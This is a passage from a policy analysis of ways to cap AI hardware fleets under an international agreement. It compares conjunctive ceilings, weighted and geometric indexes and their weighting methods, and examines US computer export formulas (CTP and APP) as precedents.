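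The rule is less robust to errors in the numbers than this makes it look, because builders have good reason to design hardware that ends up just below a ceiling, as NVIDIA did with the H20. Once many fleets are close to the limit, lowering the ceiling by 2 percent could put most of them in violation, so it is easier to correct a generous ceiling before the agreement takes effect than afterwards.

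### What the rule costs fleet B

Fleet B violates the cap because its memory value is 1.6, although it has less than a third of the permitted arithmetic speed. If its chips are all alike, the operator has to switch off 37.5 percent of them to comply, which leaves memory at 1.0 and arithmetic at 0.19 (own calculation). Under a conjunctive rule, the operator cannot keep the extra memory bandwidth by promising to stay far below the arithmetic ceiling.

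This seems harsh if the parties are mainly worried about training. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says processing speed typically limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference (running finished models). Fleet B would make slow progress on a large training run, and its owner could reasonably ask what danger the memory ceiling prevents.

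Fleet B, however, may be very good at running models. With ceilings based on 10,000 H100s, it could generate text for single users 60 percent faster than the corner fleet. It would keep some advantage up to a batch of about 89 tokens, but at 300 tokens it would be about 3.3 times slower (own calculations, considering only arithmetic and memory). For some tasks, then, fleet B is more capable than anything the agreement permits, so its violation is not just a technicality.

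How much this matters depends on how much AI progress comes from running models. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* points to reasoning models, which do more of their computing while answering a user's question. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that US controls concentrated on training hardware and overlooked inference, which also supports AI agents and automated research. Both articles argue for tighter controls on the H20, which is a reason to emphasise inference, but the hardware calculations do not depend on that position. An agreement that ignored inference would miss a growing share of how AI hardware is used.

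Raising the memory ceiling to 1.6 would make fleet B compliant, but it would also let a fleet already at 1.0 for arithmetic, interconnect and power go up to 1.6 for memory. More generally, a conjunctive rule cannot permit two specialised fleets without also permitting a generalist that matches each of them at its own speciality. If the parties want to permit one fleet with an arithmetic value of 1.8 and little memory bandwidth, and another with a memory value of 1.6 and little arithmetic speed, they must also permit a fleet with both high values, which could be much more capable than either. This seems a more serious weakness than the rule's harshness towards fleet B.

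### A rolling threshold with four parameters

In August 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would move with Chinese technology. In a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, he suggested selling China only chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip it can make itself in commercially relevant numbers (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). US intelligence agencies would assess China's chipmaking every year, and the Bureau would set the limit accordingly.

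The Bureau would define it with four "observable, auditable parameters": TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar wrote that the Bureau already used all four to control AI chips. The October 2023 control has thresholds only for TPP and performance density, though the April 2025 licence requirement also considered bandwidth. His list would have covered the H20's high memory bandwidth, which the October 2023 thresholds did not limit.

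He also wanted to cap China's total computing power, including both imported and domestic chips, at 10 percent of that of the United States. This would address the lack of a limit on the number of chips, a problem he described as "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips".

The letter does not explain how the four parameters combine, and Moolenaar left the definitions of the metrics for later work with the Bureau. A conjunctive reading seems the most natural, because a chip that is far better on one parameter is hard to describe as a marginal improvement. But the choice would decide real cases. According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it calls China's best chip. The table divides each NVIDIA chip's values by the 910C's and treats anything up to 1.1 as marginal (own calculations,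 using two of the four parameters):

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Every value ≤ 1.1 | Average ≤ 1.1 | Smallest value ≤ 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.20 | 1.25 | fails | 0.72, passes | 0.20, passes |
| H100 | 1.32 | 1.05 | fails | 1.18, fails | 1.05, passes |
| H200 | 1.32 | 1.50 | fails | 1.41, fails | 1.32, fails |

The conjunctive rule would block all three chips, while a rule based on the smallest value would allow the H100, a chip that US controls were meant to keep out of China.

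The reference chip is uncertain too. McGuire reports that two chips Huawei planned for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C, and that most of the silicon in earlier Ascend chips may have come from Taiwan. The letter does not say whether the threshold should fall if China's newest chips are slower, or what should happen if one Chinese chip is fastest at arithmetic and another has the most memory bandwidth. If the Bureau took each ceiling from whichever chip was best on that parameter, a chip that reached every ceiling would be better than any that China makes, and US companies could sell it.

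## Weighted indexes and the choice of weights

Unlike separate ceilings, a weighted index can permit specialised fleets without permitting a generalist that combines their strengths, because it limits the weighted total across all four dimensions. Suppose one fleet has values of 1.8 for arithmetic and 0.3 for memory, another has 0.3 for arithmetic and 1.6 for memory, and both have 0.7 for interconnect and power. With equal weights, they score 0.88 and 0.83, so both pass. A fleet with 1.8 for arithmetic, 1.6 for memory and the same interconnect and power values would score 1.20 and fail (own calculations).

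The difficulty is choosing the weights, because each party would benefit from a particular set of wrong ones.

### Weights as exchange rates

The index sets one limit on the weighted sum:

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + w4·x4 ≤ 1

A party that has reached the cap can increase one dimension only by reducing another. For each unit of x1 it gives up, it can add w1/w2 units of x2, so the ratio of the two weights is an exchange rate, in this case between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

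Suppose the ceilings again equal what 10,000 H100s provide, and the weights are 0.5 for arithmetic and 0.2 for memory bandwidth. A party that gives up 1 percent of the arithmetic ceiling, or 99 quadrillion operations per second, can add 2.5 percent of the memory bandwidth ceiling, or about 840 terabytes per second. With equal weights, it could add only 335 terabytes per second (own calculations).

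The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indexes that rank countries written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that people usually think of a weight as the importance of a variable, whereas in a linear index it is a trade-off. Negotiators could easily make this mistake. They would get a usable weight by asking how much extra memory bandwidth a party should get for giving up a tenth of its arithmetic, not by asking how important memory bandwidth is.

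The ceilings affect the exchange rate too, since halving a ceiling has the same effect as doubling the weight. A delegation that loses the argument about weights can therefore seek the same result by arguing for different ceilings. The word "ceiling" is misleading, because a party may exceed one if it stays low enough in the other dimensions. If a dimension has a weight of 0.1, a party with nothing in the other dimensions could hold ten times the ceiling.

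An equally weighted index would let a party own about 13,700 H20s, with 1.64 times the memory ceiling, or about 9,000 H200s, with 1.29 times (own calculations). Four separate ceilings would allow only 8,375 H20s.

### Who gains from each way of setting weights

Under a cap, a party wants a low weight on whatever it has most of. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running models, has a memory bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, a speed of 3.4 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and a power rating of 700 watts. It has 4.6 times the H100's memory bandwidth but only 1.7 times its 8-bit speed. Under a cap that allows 10,000 H100s whatever the weights, a party could own about 6,400 Jalapeños if memory bandwidth had a weight of 0.1 and arithmetic 0.4. If those two weights were swapped, it could own about 4,100 (own calculations,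 with weights of 0.25 each for interconnect and power and assuming the makers count interconnect bandwidth in the same way).

Equal weights are the easiest to agree on, and the OECD notes that most composite indicators use them. But it also warns that they can disguise a lack of evidence for the weights. With equal weights, how much each type of hardware counts depends heavily on how negotiators draw up the list. If the parties split memory into bandwidth and capacity and gave all five dimensions equal weights, memory would have 40 percent of the total instead of 25. Equal weights also favour parties with the newest chips, because a quarter of the index is power and newer chips perform more operations per watt.

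Statistical methods of choosing weights suit fleets badly, even though they look more objective. Principal components analysis, for example, derives weights from the correlations between variables. Every extra chip adds to all four dimensions, so the four values will usually rise together, and the resulting index would mostly reflect how many chips each party has. According to the OECD, such weights only correct for overlapping information and do not measure importance.

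Expert judgement at least addresses the right question, if the experts are asked properly. In the budget allocation method that the OECD describes, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the variables. The method works best with at most 10 to 12 variables, so four should be manageable. The bigger problem is that governments would choose the experts. Suppose the weights are the average of two experts' points, and both experts honestly think memory bandwidth deserves 30 out of 100. If one of them gives it zero because their government plans to buy memory-heavy chips, the weight on memory bandwidth falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Every party can then hold twice as much memory bandwidth for the same addition to the index. The OECD is cautious about using such methods internationally because there is often no shared policy to base the weights on.

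Statisticians could derive the weights from market prices, so that the delegations would not have to choose them. They would compare the prices of many chips, estimate what buyers pay for each extra unit of speed or bandwidth, and use those amounts as weights. But the price data are poor, because NVIDIA usually publishes no official price for its top data-centre chips and large buyers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave roughly a third of the chips out of their price analysis. They also put NVIDIA's share of data-centre GPU sales above 90 percent, so one company's pricing would largely determine the weights in an international agreement.

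Price also reflects scarcity and commercial value, which may have little to do with danger. If memory is expensive, it gets a high weight, which favours builders of arithmetic-heavy training clusters. Price-based weights would also keep changing. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that a dollar spent on NVIDIA's data-centre chips bought about 41 percent more 16-bit arithmetic each year but only about 8 percent more memory bandwidth. If weights followed these costs, memory's weight relative to arithmetic would rise by about 31 percent a year (own calculation, assigning the chip's full price to each dimension in turn).

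### Weights from measured performance

Weights based on measured hardware performance seem the most defensible. Engineers would run the same AI task on many systems and use regression to estimate how much each dimension contributes to speed. One convenient form estimates an exponent for each dimension, roughly the percentage by which speed rises when that dimension rises by 1 percent.

Comparing the H100 with the H200 nearly isolates the effect of memory bandwidth, because the two chips have the same arithmetic speed and the H200 has 43 percent more bandwidth. If a task runs 43 percent faster on the H200, its memory exponent is 1. If it runs 20 percent faster, the exponent is about 0.5, and if it runs no faster, the exponent is 0 (own calculations, ignoring the H200's larger memory). The exponent would be close to 1 for answering a single user and close to 0 for answering hundreds at once.

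So the choice of task largely determines the weights. A party that mostly trains models would want the regression to use tasks limited by memory, because this would give arithmetic a low weight in the index, while a party that mostly runs models would want it to use training tasks. Even if the parties agreed to use inference, they could still disagree about the weights. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the amount of arithmetic AI agents need per unit of memory bandwidth and capacity varies substantially, depending on the agent's job and the model's design.

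Most chips are also less informative than the H100 and H200, because newer chips tend to improve on every rating at once, which makes it hard to tell which improvement made a task faster. Extra watts do not speed up a chip whose other three ratings stay the same, so a regression might give power a weight near zero, however useful power is to inspectors.

The research organisation Epoch AI published a measure of AI chip performance in November 2026, calculated from a model of the hardware instead of by fitting a regression. Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced it as a way to compare chips by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("The combined power of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year") that the measure estimates how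 many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process.

On this measure, an NVIDIA GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of an H200. Its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic is probably only about 2.3 times the H200's, based on the 4,500 trillion operations per second that Del Sozzo and colleagues list for the closely related B300. If an index counted only 8-bit arithmetic, a party could replace H200s with GB300s and get about 3.5 times the inference capacity at the same score (own calculations).

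According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. iXBT reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips supplied about 73 percent of the inference capacity by mid-2026 but only 50 percent of the peak arithmetic. An index that gave arithmetic a heavy weight would therefore favor the owners of these chips.

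These figures are not reliable enough to write into an agreement, because they describe one type of workload and ignore differences in software. In a check with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the calculated throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the comparison between chips would not change, but if software gets closer to the theoretical limit on older chips, the eightfold advantage is an overestimate.

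The OECD also describes a "benefit of the doubt" approach, which spares countries from having to agree on weights by giving each one the weights that produce its best score. Under a cap the best score is the lowest, so each party would put all its weight on its smallest value, and the index would become the minimum-based cap. If inspectors instead chose the least favourable weights for each party, they would put all the weight on its largest value, which gives the conjunctive rule.

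### Testing the weights on two fleets

Fleet B has a lot of memory bandwidth and little arithmetic speed, while fleet C has fast arithmetic and slow links. Four sets of weights produce all four possible combinations of verdicts (own calculations):

| Weights: arithmetic, memory, interconnect, power | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.90, passes | 1.15, fails |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.02, fails | 0.78, passes |
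| 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.17, fails | 1.10, fails |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.86, passes | 0.92, passes |

Each of these sets of weights is plausible. Parties worried about large training runs might put 0.6 on interconnect, and parties worried about inference might put 0.5 on memory. Much smaller changes in the weights can also change whether a fleet complies. Starting from equal weights, moving 8 percentage points from arithmetic to memory puts fleet B in violation, and moving 11 points from arithmetic to interconnect makes fleet C compliant. Fleet A scores 0.90 under any weights that sum to 1.

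The OECD recommends testing an index with both uncertainty analysis and sensitivity analysis. Uncertainty analysis varies all the doubtful choices together, including the list of variables, the normalisation, the weights and the aggregation method, and shows how much the results spread. Sensitivity analysis estimates how much of that spread comes from each choice. Index builders usually report the results as a range of ranks for each country, but for a cap it would be more useful to report how often each fleet passes.

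If only the weights vary, and every set of positive weights that sum to 1 is equally likely, fleet B passes in 69 percent of cases and fleet C in 24 percent (own calculations). The verdicts under equal weights, a pass for B and a fail for C, are therefore the more common ones, but many other weights reverse them. In practice the parties would rule out extreme weights first, which would make the test more informative.

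A sensitivity test shows which ceilings negotiators should spend the most time on. With equal weights, memory contributes 0.40 of fleet B's 0.90, and arithmetic contributes 0.075. Cutting the memory ceiling by 20 percent raises the index to exactly 1.00, while the same cut to the arithmetic ceiling raises it only to 0.92 (own calculations). An error in the memory ceiling therefore matters about five times as much for this fleet.

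The parties could run these tests on hypothetical fleets before they discuss their own, because once each delegation knows which weights favour its hardware, it will find reasons to call those weights plausible. Robust results would not prove that the index measures the right thing, so the tests cannot replace a sound theory of what it is meant to measure. The OECD treats that theory as the most important ingredient of an index.

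### How much a builder gains from wrong weights

So far the fleets have been fixed. A builder who knows the weights can design a fleet around them, and with one assumption it is possible to calculate the gain. Suppose a fleet's true capability is the product of its normalised values, each raised to a power:

capability = x1^a1 · x2^a2 · x3^a3 · x4^a4

The exponents a1 to a4 are positive and sum to 1. A fleet exactly at every ceiling has a capability of 1, which is the level the parties meant to allow.

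The builder wants the most capability for an index of 1. A small addition to x_i raises capability by a proportion of a_i/x_i for each unit added, and each unit uses up w_i of the index. The best fleet must get the same return everywhere, since otherwise the builder could move some of its budget to a better use. This means that a_i/(w_i·x_i) is the same for all four dimensions. Because both the powers and the terms w_i·x_i sum to 1, the common value must be 1, so

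x_i = a_i/w_i

The builder holds more than the ceiling wherever the weight is lower than the true power, and less wherever it is higher. Substituting these values into the formula for capability gives the factor by which the fleet exceeds the intended cap:

gain = exp(a1·ln(a1/w1) + a2·ln(a2/w2) + a3·ln(a3/w3) + a4·ln(a4/w4))

The gain is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when every weight matches its power. For invented powers of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights from the earlier table give these results (own calculations):

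| Weights | Best permitted fleet | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 (correct) | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.24 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 2.5, 3.0, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 5.0, 1.5, 0.17, 1.0 | 2.11 |

Small errors in the weights have little effect. With weights of 0.45 and 0.35 for arithmetic and memory instead of 0.5 and 0.3, the builder gains only 0.6 percent. Large errors are much worse, especially when an important dimension has a very low weight. If its weight is zero, the gain has no limit, which is the same problem as a missing ceiling.

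The parties could cancel the gain by lowering the cap. If they use equal weights and expect a gain of 1.24, a cap of about 0.80 would bring the best fleet's capability back to 1. But it would also put fleet A in violation, even though it stays within every ceiling and does not exploit the weights.

Builders cannot choose the four values as freely as the formula assumes. Under equal weights, the best fleet would have twice the arithmetic ceiling while using 0.4 of the power ceiling, so its chips would have to perform five times as many operations per watt as an H100. A B200 performs only about 1.6 times as many as an H100. If the builder could choose only among the H100, H200 and H20, a fleet of H200s would be best, with a gain of 0.5 percent (own calculations). The gain would probably grow once companies designed chips for the index, as NVIDIA did with the H20 for the US thresholds.

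The product form is an assumption, chosen largely because it simplifies the algebra. It lets the builder make up for a shortage of one input with more of another, which is often impossible in real systems. It also gives a fleet without links a capability of zero, although its chips can still work separately. The powers depend on the task too. For a task that memory alone limits, memory has a power of 1 and the other dimensions have 0, so the formula gives a gain of 4 under equal weights. Nobody could reach this upper bound, because it assumes a fleet with no arithmetic speed and no electricity.

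### A geometric index is a weak cap

Negotiators who dislike the constant exchange rate of a linear index might consider a geometric one, which multiplies the values instead of adding them:

x1^w1 · x2^w2 · x3^w3 · x4^w4 ≤ 1

In a ranking of countries, geometric aggregation makes it harder for high scores to make up for a low one. A country with a very low health score would need extremely high scores elsewhere to reach a good total. The OECD therefore recommends geometric aggregation to index builders who want to limit this kind of compensation.

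This effect weakens a cap, because a party wants its total to be low. One very low value pulls the whole product down and makes room for large excesses on other dimensions. With equal weights, a fleet at 1 percent of the interconnect ceiling could hold 4.6 times the ceiling on each of the other three dimensions, compared with 1.33 times under a linear index (own calculations).

Fleet C's geometric index is 1.01, so it narrowly fails. Its operator can make it pass by slowing the links from 0.40 of the ceiling to 0.385, while leaving arithmetic 80 percent over its ceiling. Under the linear index, fleet C would score 1.05 and fail even if the operator removed the links (own calculations).

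In a geometric index, the ratio of two weights sets the exchange rate between percentage changes, as the OECD points out. With equal weights, a party that halves its interconnect value can always double its arithmetic. It gives up a lot of interconnect by going from 1.0 to 0.5 and almost none by going from 0.02 to 0.01, but both allow the same doubling.

If capability were a product of powers and the weights matched those powers exactly, the geometric index would measure capability perfectly and nobody could game it. With wrong weights, it does much worse than the linear index. For example, with the earlier powers of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and equal weights, a fleet with ten times the arithmetic ceiling, a tenth of the interconnect ceiling and 1.0 for the other two has a geometric index of exactly 1 but a capability of 2.5. Using a hundred times and a hundredth instead raises capability to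 6.3, and more extreme ratios raise it without limit. Under the linear index, the same builder could reach at most 1.24 (own calculations).

### Unequal growth and fixed weights

Even correct weights may not stay correct, because chips improve much faster on some dimensions than on others. The table gives average growth per year. Del Sozzo and colleagues provide the figures for NVIDIA's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, and *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides those for server hardware over 20 years, which are converted here from two-year rates.

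| Dimension | NVIDIA's top chip each year | All NVIDIA data-centre chips | Server hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 69% | 62% | 73% |
| Memory bandwidth | 30% | 23% | 26% |
| Interconnect bandwidth | not given | not given | 18% |
| Power | 9% | 5% | not given |

The rates depend on which chips researchers include. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older analysis, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, which is growth of about 35 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute Epoch AI's lower estimates to its wider range of devices and its separate treatment of the specialised units that do most AI arithmetic. But the growth rates are in the same order in both datasets in the table, with arithmetic speed growing fastest by a wide margin.

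These rates are per chip, and fleets can grow much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped grew 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, which must mostly reflect the number of chips. An index with fixed weights can handle growth in the number of chips, because doubling the number of identical chips in a fleet doubles its score.

Changes in the chips are harder to handle. Suppose a party starts at every ceiling, with equal weights, and after five years replaces each chip with a new one. If interconnect grows at the server rate and the other quantities grow at the rates for all NVIDIA data-centre chips, the party will be at 11.3 times the ceiling for arithmetic, 2.8 times for memory, 2.3 times for interconnect and 1.3 times for power. Arithmetic then makes up 64 percent of the index and power 7 percent, although each still has a weight of 0.25. With Epoch AI's slower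 growth rate for arithmetic, that 64 percent would be 42 percent (own calculations).

To comply, the party has to cut its chip count to about 23 percent of the original. The remaining fleet has 2.6 times the arithmetic ceiling, 0.63 times the memory ceiling and 0.28 times the power ceiling. If the true exponents are still 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, its capability is 1.15 (own calculations), so the party has exceeded the intended cap by 15 percent just by buying ordinary new chips.

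The OECD considers fixed weights reasonable for tracking a set of variables over time, but says weights should change if the index is meant to set priorities. A cap needs some stability in its weights and some room to change them. Fixed weights make the limit predictable and keep the exchange rate between operations and bytes constant. A constant rate is an advantage as long as AI tasks use the two in the same proportions, but a shift from training to inference would probably make memory more valuable.

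The parties could reset the ceilings every few years to what 10,000 of the newest chips provide. This would make the four shares equal again but also raise the arithmetic ceiling elevenfold. They could avoid that by basing the new ceilings on fewer chips, but then they would have to agree on how many new chips are equivalent to 10,000 old ones, which requires deciding how much memory bandwidth is worth in arithmetic.

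## Weighted formulas that governments have used

Governments have set such exchange rates before, including for computers. From August 1991 to April 2006, the United States controlled computer exports with a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). It gave each machine one score in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), and part of the score depended on the links between processors. CTP is therefore the closest precedent for a formula combining the dimensions of an AI fleet. Diplomats have also tried to use weighted totals for warships and for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they agreed on weights only for the chemicals.

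### How CTP combined arithmetic and links

Exporters calculated CTP in three steps, set out in the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (October 2001). The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the formula in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), published in the Federal Register.

Exporters began with each processor's rate, the number of operations it could perform per second. A processor that needed 0.025 microseconds for a floating-point multiplication had a rate of 40 million operations per second. Whole-number additions counted for a third as much.

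They then adjusted the rate for word length, another name for bit length:

adjusted rate = rate × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 0.67 for 32-bit numbers and 0.5 for 16-bit numbers. It gives short numbers more weight than TPP does, since TPP counts a 16-bit operation as a quarter of a 64-bit one. If a processor could handle several word lengths, the highest result counted.

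The last step combined the processors, starting with the fastest:

CTP = P1 + C2·P2 + C3·P3 + … + Cn·Pn

P1 to Pn are the adjusted rates. The fastest processor counted in full, and the exporter multiplied each further one by a coefficient C. For processors that shared memory, C was 0.75. For processors with separate memories, it depended on the links:

C = base × min(link speed ÷ 20 MB/s, 1)

The base was 0.75 for processors 2 to 32, 0.60 for processors 33 to 64, 0.45 for processors 65 to 256 and 0.30 for processors above 256. The link speed was the total speed of all data channels connected to the processor.

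Take four processors of 40 Mtops each, with separate memories (own calculations):

| Link speed | Coefficient | CTP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MB/s | 0.19 | 62.5 |
| 10 MB/s | 0.375 | 85 |
| 20 MB/s | 0.75 | 130 |
| 1,000 MB/s | 0.75 | 130 |

Doubling the link speed from 10 to 20 MB/s raises the score by half, but speeds above 20 MB/s add nothing more. Link speed only determines how much of each additional processor counts. This is closer to how a cluster works than a linear index would be, since a linear index would add points for links even with no processors attached.

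An exporter could exploit this by choosing slow links. Thirteen of the same processors with 5 MB/s links also score 130, but they have more than three times the arithmetic speed of the four. The buyer would get a much better computer for work that needs little communication. The falling base also favoured large numbers of processors, because 1,000 identical processors with fast links counted as only about 353 (own calculations).

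### How the link term stopped mattering

If a processor's adjusted rate was above 50 Mtops, exporters ignored the link term and used a coefficient of 0.75 for processors 2 to 12. This exception created a large jump in the score. Twelve 50-Mtops processors with 5 MB/s links scored 153, while twelve 51-Mtops processors with the same links scored 472 (own calculations).

Chips soon far exceeded the 50 Mtops line. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, put a single Intel Itanium chip at 6,500 Mtops and most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000. The formula no longer included the link term for ordinary machines with up to twelve processors, so a machine with twelve identical processors scored 9.25 times as much as one processor.

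The term still applied from the thirteenth processor onwards, but 20 MB/s had become very slow. Another entry in the October 2001 list controlled equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, over 60 times as fast. Any serious machine would have easily exceeded 20 MB/s, so its score depended only on the speed and number of its processors.

A threshold set as a ratio of link speed to processor speed would have stayed useful longer than a fixed link speed. In the example, a processor of 40 Mtops needed 20 MB/s for full credit, or 0.5 MB/s per Mtops. If the formula had kept that ratio, an Itanium would have needed links of 3,250 MB/s for full credit (own calculation). Slow links would have continued to lower the score, and the formula would have behaved much like a minimum of arithmetic and interconnect.

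Raising the control threshold could not fix this, but it was the adjustment that the US government made most often. McLoughlin and Fergusson list the licensing limits for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. The limit was 7,000 Mtops in 1996 and reached 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase. They report that the last increase was prompted by the Itanium, since a popular server with 32 processors would have a CTP of 190,000. (The formula gives only about 158,000 for 32 chips of 6,500 Mtops, so the server presumably used a faster version.)

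GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, criticised the government for basing these limits on which computers were widely available, without clearly identifying the security interests at stake at each level of performance. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) had already pointed out that Mtops measured a machine's raw speed, not its performance on a given application. By the end of 2000, GAO wanted to abandon the measure, partly because it ignored memory retrieval times and interconnection methods. CTP did have a term for interconnection, so the complaint is consistent with that term no longer having any effect.

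Clusters were an even bigger problem because exporters did not add up the speeds of processors connected by a local area network. A hundred networked desktops of 10,000 Mtops each scored only 10,000, although their combined speed was more than five times the 190,000 limit (own calculation). According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already linking less powerful machines to get more computing power.

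### Bell's objections

Gordon Bell, chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, had predicted some of these problems in *If you like pointless exercises* (1991), a newspaper column about the proposed formula. He objected mainly that CTP had no physical meaning, because no machine could deliver the performance it implied. The measure it replaced, processor data rate, was close to the peak speed that manufacturers advertised, and anyone could check it by experiment. CTP combined logic, whole-number and floating-point operations with word lengths, data rates and what he called random constants. He argued that this would make it rate real computers too high or too low at random.

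He complained in particular that a machine that did fast logic on short numbers could score the same as one that did 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Under the 2001 text, six simple logic operations on 16-bit numbers counted as much as one 64-bit floating-point operation (own calculation, for a processor that does only logic). It is hard to think of a task for which that ratio is right. A processor with no floating-point arithmetic, for example, is little use for simulating a weapon, however many logic operations it performs.

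Bell also warned that buyers could assemble a supercomputer from machines that each fell below the control threshold, and the clusters of the late 1990s proved him right. A limit on single AI chips has the same problem if it does not also limit their number.

He proposed that the government instead use standard benchmark programs, chosen according to what it wanted to control. One candidate was Linpack, which measures how fast a computer solves large systems of equations. Benchmarks would have tied the score to real work, but the Bureau wanted a rating that did not depend on software. Its 2006 guide, *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, notes that better software tuning can sometimes double an application's performance. An exporter who wanted a low benchmark score could skip the tuning and let the buyer do it later.

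### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with a new method for computers, though it kept CTP for some rules on microprocessors. GAO reports that experts from government and industry had worked out this simpler method in the spring and summer of 2004. The United States and Japan then proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, and the members accepted it unanimously in December 2005.

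The Bureau gave two main reasons for dropping CTP:

- **It overstated ordinary chips.** Exporters had to count operations on short numbers, which cheap processors perform quickly for sound and video. This could exaggerate a machine's capability for scientific work by up to a factor of two.
- **It ranked the wrong machines together.** CTP put off-the-shelf systems beside vector supercomputers, special machines that apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. The Bureau considered the vector machines much more important for national security.

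The word-length factor helps explain the overstatement. If a chip's floating-point speed doubles each time the word length halves, its adjusted rate is twice as high at 16 bits as at 64 bits (own calculation). Exporters had to use the higher figure.

The Bureau also considered formulas that included memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both, but rejected them because they raised problems of definition or required even more of the manufacturers' confidential data than CTP did. Both objections are weaker for AI chips today, since applicants under the January 2026 rule already declare both bandwidths. But because that rule sets a separate threshold for memory bandwidth, the Bureau still hasn't had to decide how to weight it against operations per second.

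The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only floating-point operations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

APP = W1·R1 + W2·R2 + … + Wn·Rn

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The control began above 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). A computer could therefore reach a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per second with vector processors, or 2.5 trillion with non-vector processors, before the control applied (own calculations).

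These weights have a clearer meaning than the coefficients in CTP because they roughly convert peak speed into the speed each type of machine sustained in practice. The Bureau based them on an analysis of applications and on Linpack results, and called the 0.3 a rough approximation. Benchmarks therefore influenced the rule, as Bell had wanted, but the governments used them only once, to choose the two weights. After that, an exporter could usually calculate APP from public data sheets and had little opportunity to manipulate a test.

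The weights were probably easier for the 40 countries to accept because they applied to sales to others. A high weight could reduce a manufacturer's exports, but it did not limit any member's own computers. A cap on AI hardware would limit each party's own fleet.

APP gives no weight to memory or interconnect bandwidth, but links still matter a great deal, because they determine which processors belong in the sum. The Bureau's guide includes ratings for several machines:

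| Machine | Processors | Links | APP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E (vector) | 1,024 | proprietary | 16.6 WT |
| Cray XT3 | 1,024 | proprietary | 1.60 WT |
| SGI Altix 4700 | 10,240 | proprietary within groups of 512, standard between groups | 0.98 WT |
| Cluster of four-processor servers | any number | Ethernet | 0.006 WT |

The Cray XT3 and the Ethernet cluster use processors of the same family and speed. With 1,024 processors each, the Cray would have 256 times the cluster's rating (own calculation). The Altix has the same rating as one of its 20 groups, because exporters did not add up processors across industry-standard networks such as Ethernet and InfiniBand. Regulators had tried to measure links on a sliding scale in CTP, but APP replaced that scale with a yes-or-no test of network type.

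This rule made sense for export controls in 2006. China already had commodity clusters among the world's 500 fastest computers, so the United States could not stop others from building them, and the Bureau considered this when it set the 0.75 threshold. The rule would not work for a cap on AI hardware. AI companies often connect their servers with InfiniBand or Ethernet, so a fleet of 10,000 H100s in eight-chip servers could get the same rating as a single server.

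An even more basic problem is that APP ignores arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits. The governments excluded shorter numbers because they wanted to measure scientific computing. AI developers now do most of their work in 16 bits or fewer, so a company could design an excellent AI chip that has an APP of zero because it cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

Even a formula this simple needed interpretation. Sun's T2000 server had eight processor cores that shared one floating-point unit. The unit could accept a new operation every cycle, but each core had to wait 26 cycles for its previous addition to finish. The guide therefore counts 8/26 of an operation per cycle, less than a third of what the unit could accept. It also rates a computer as shipped, even if the manufacturer can later unlock more speed for a fee. The rating is recalculated only when such an upgrade takes place,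 so the parties to an AI agreement with the same provision would need a way to find out about every upgrade.

### Ozone-depleting substances

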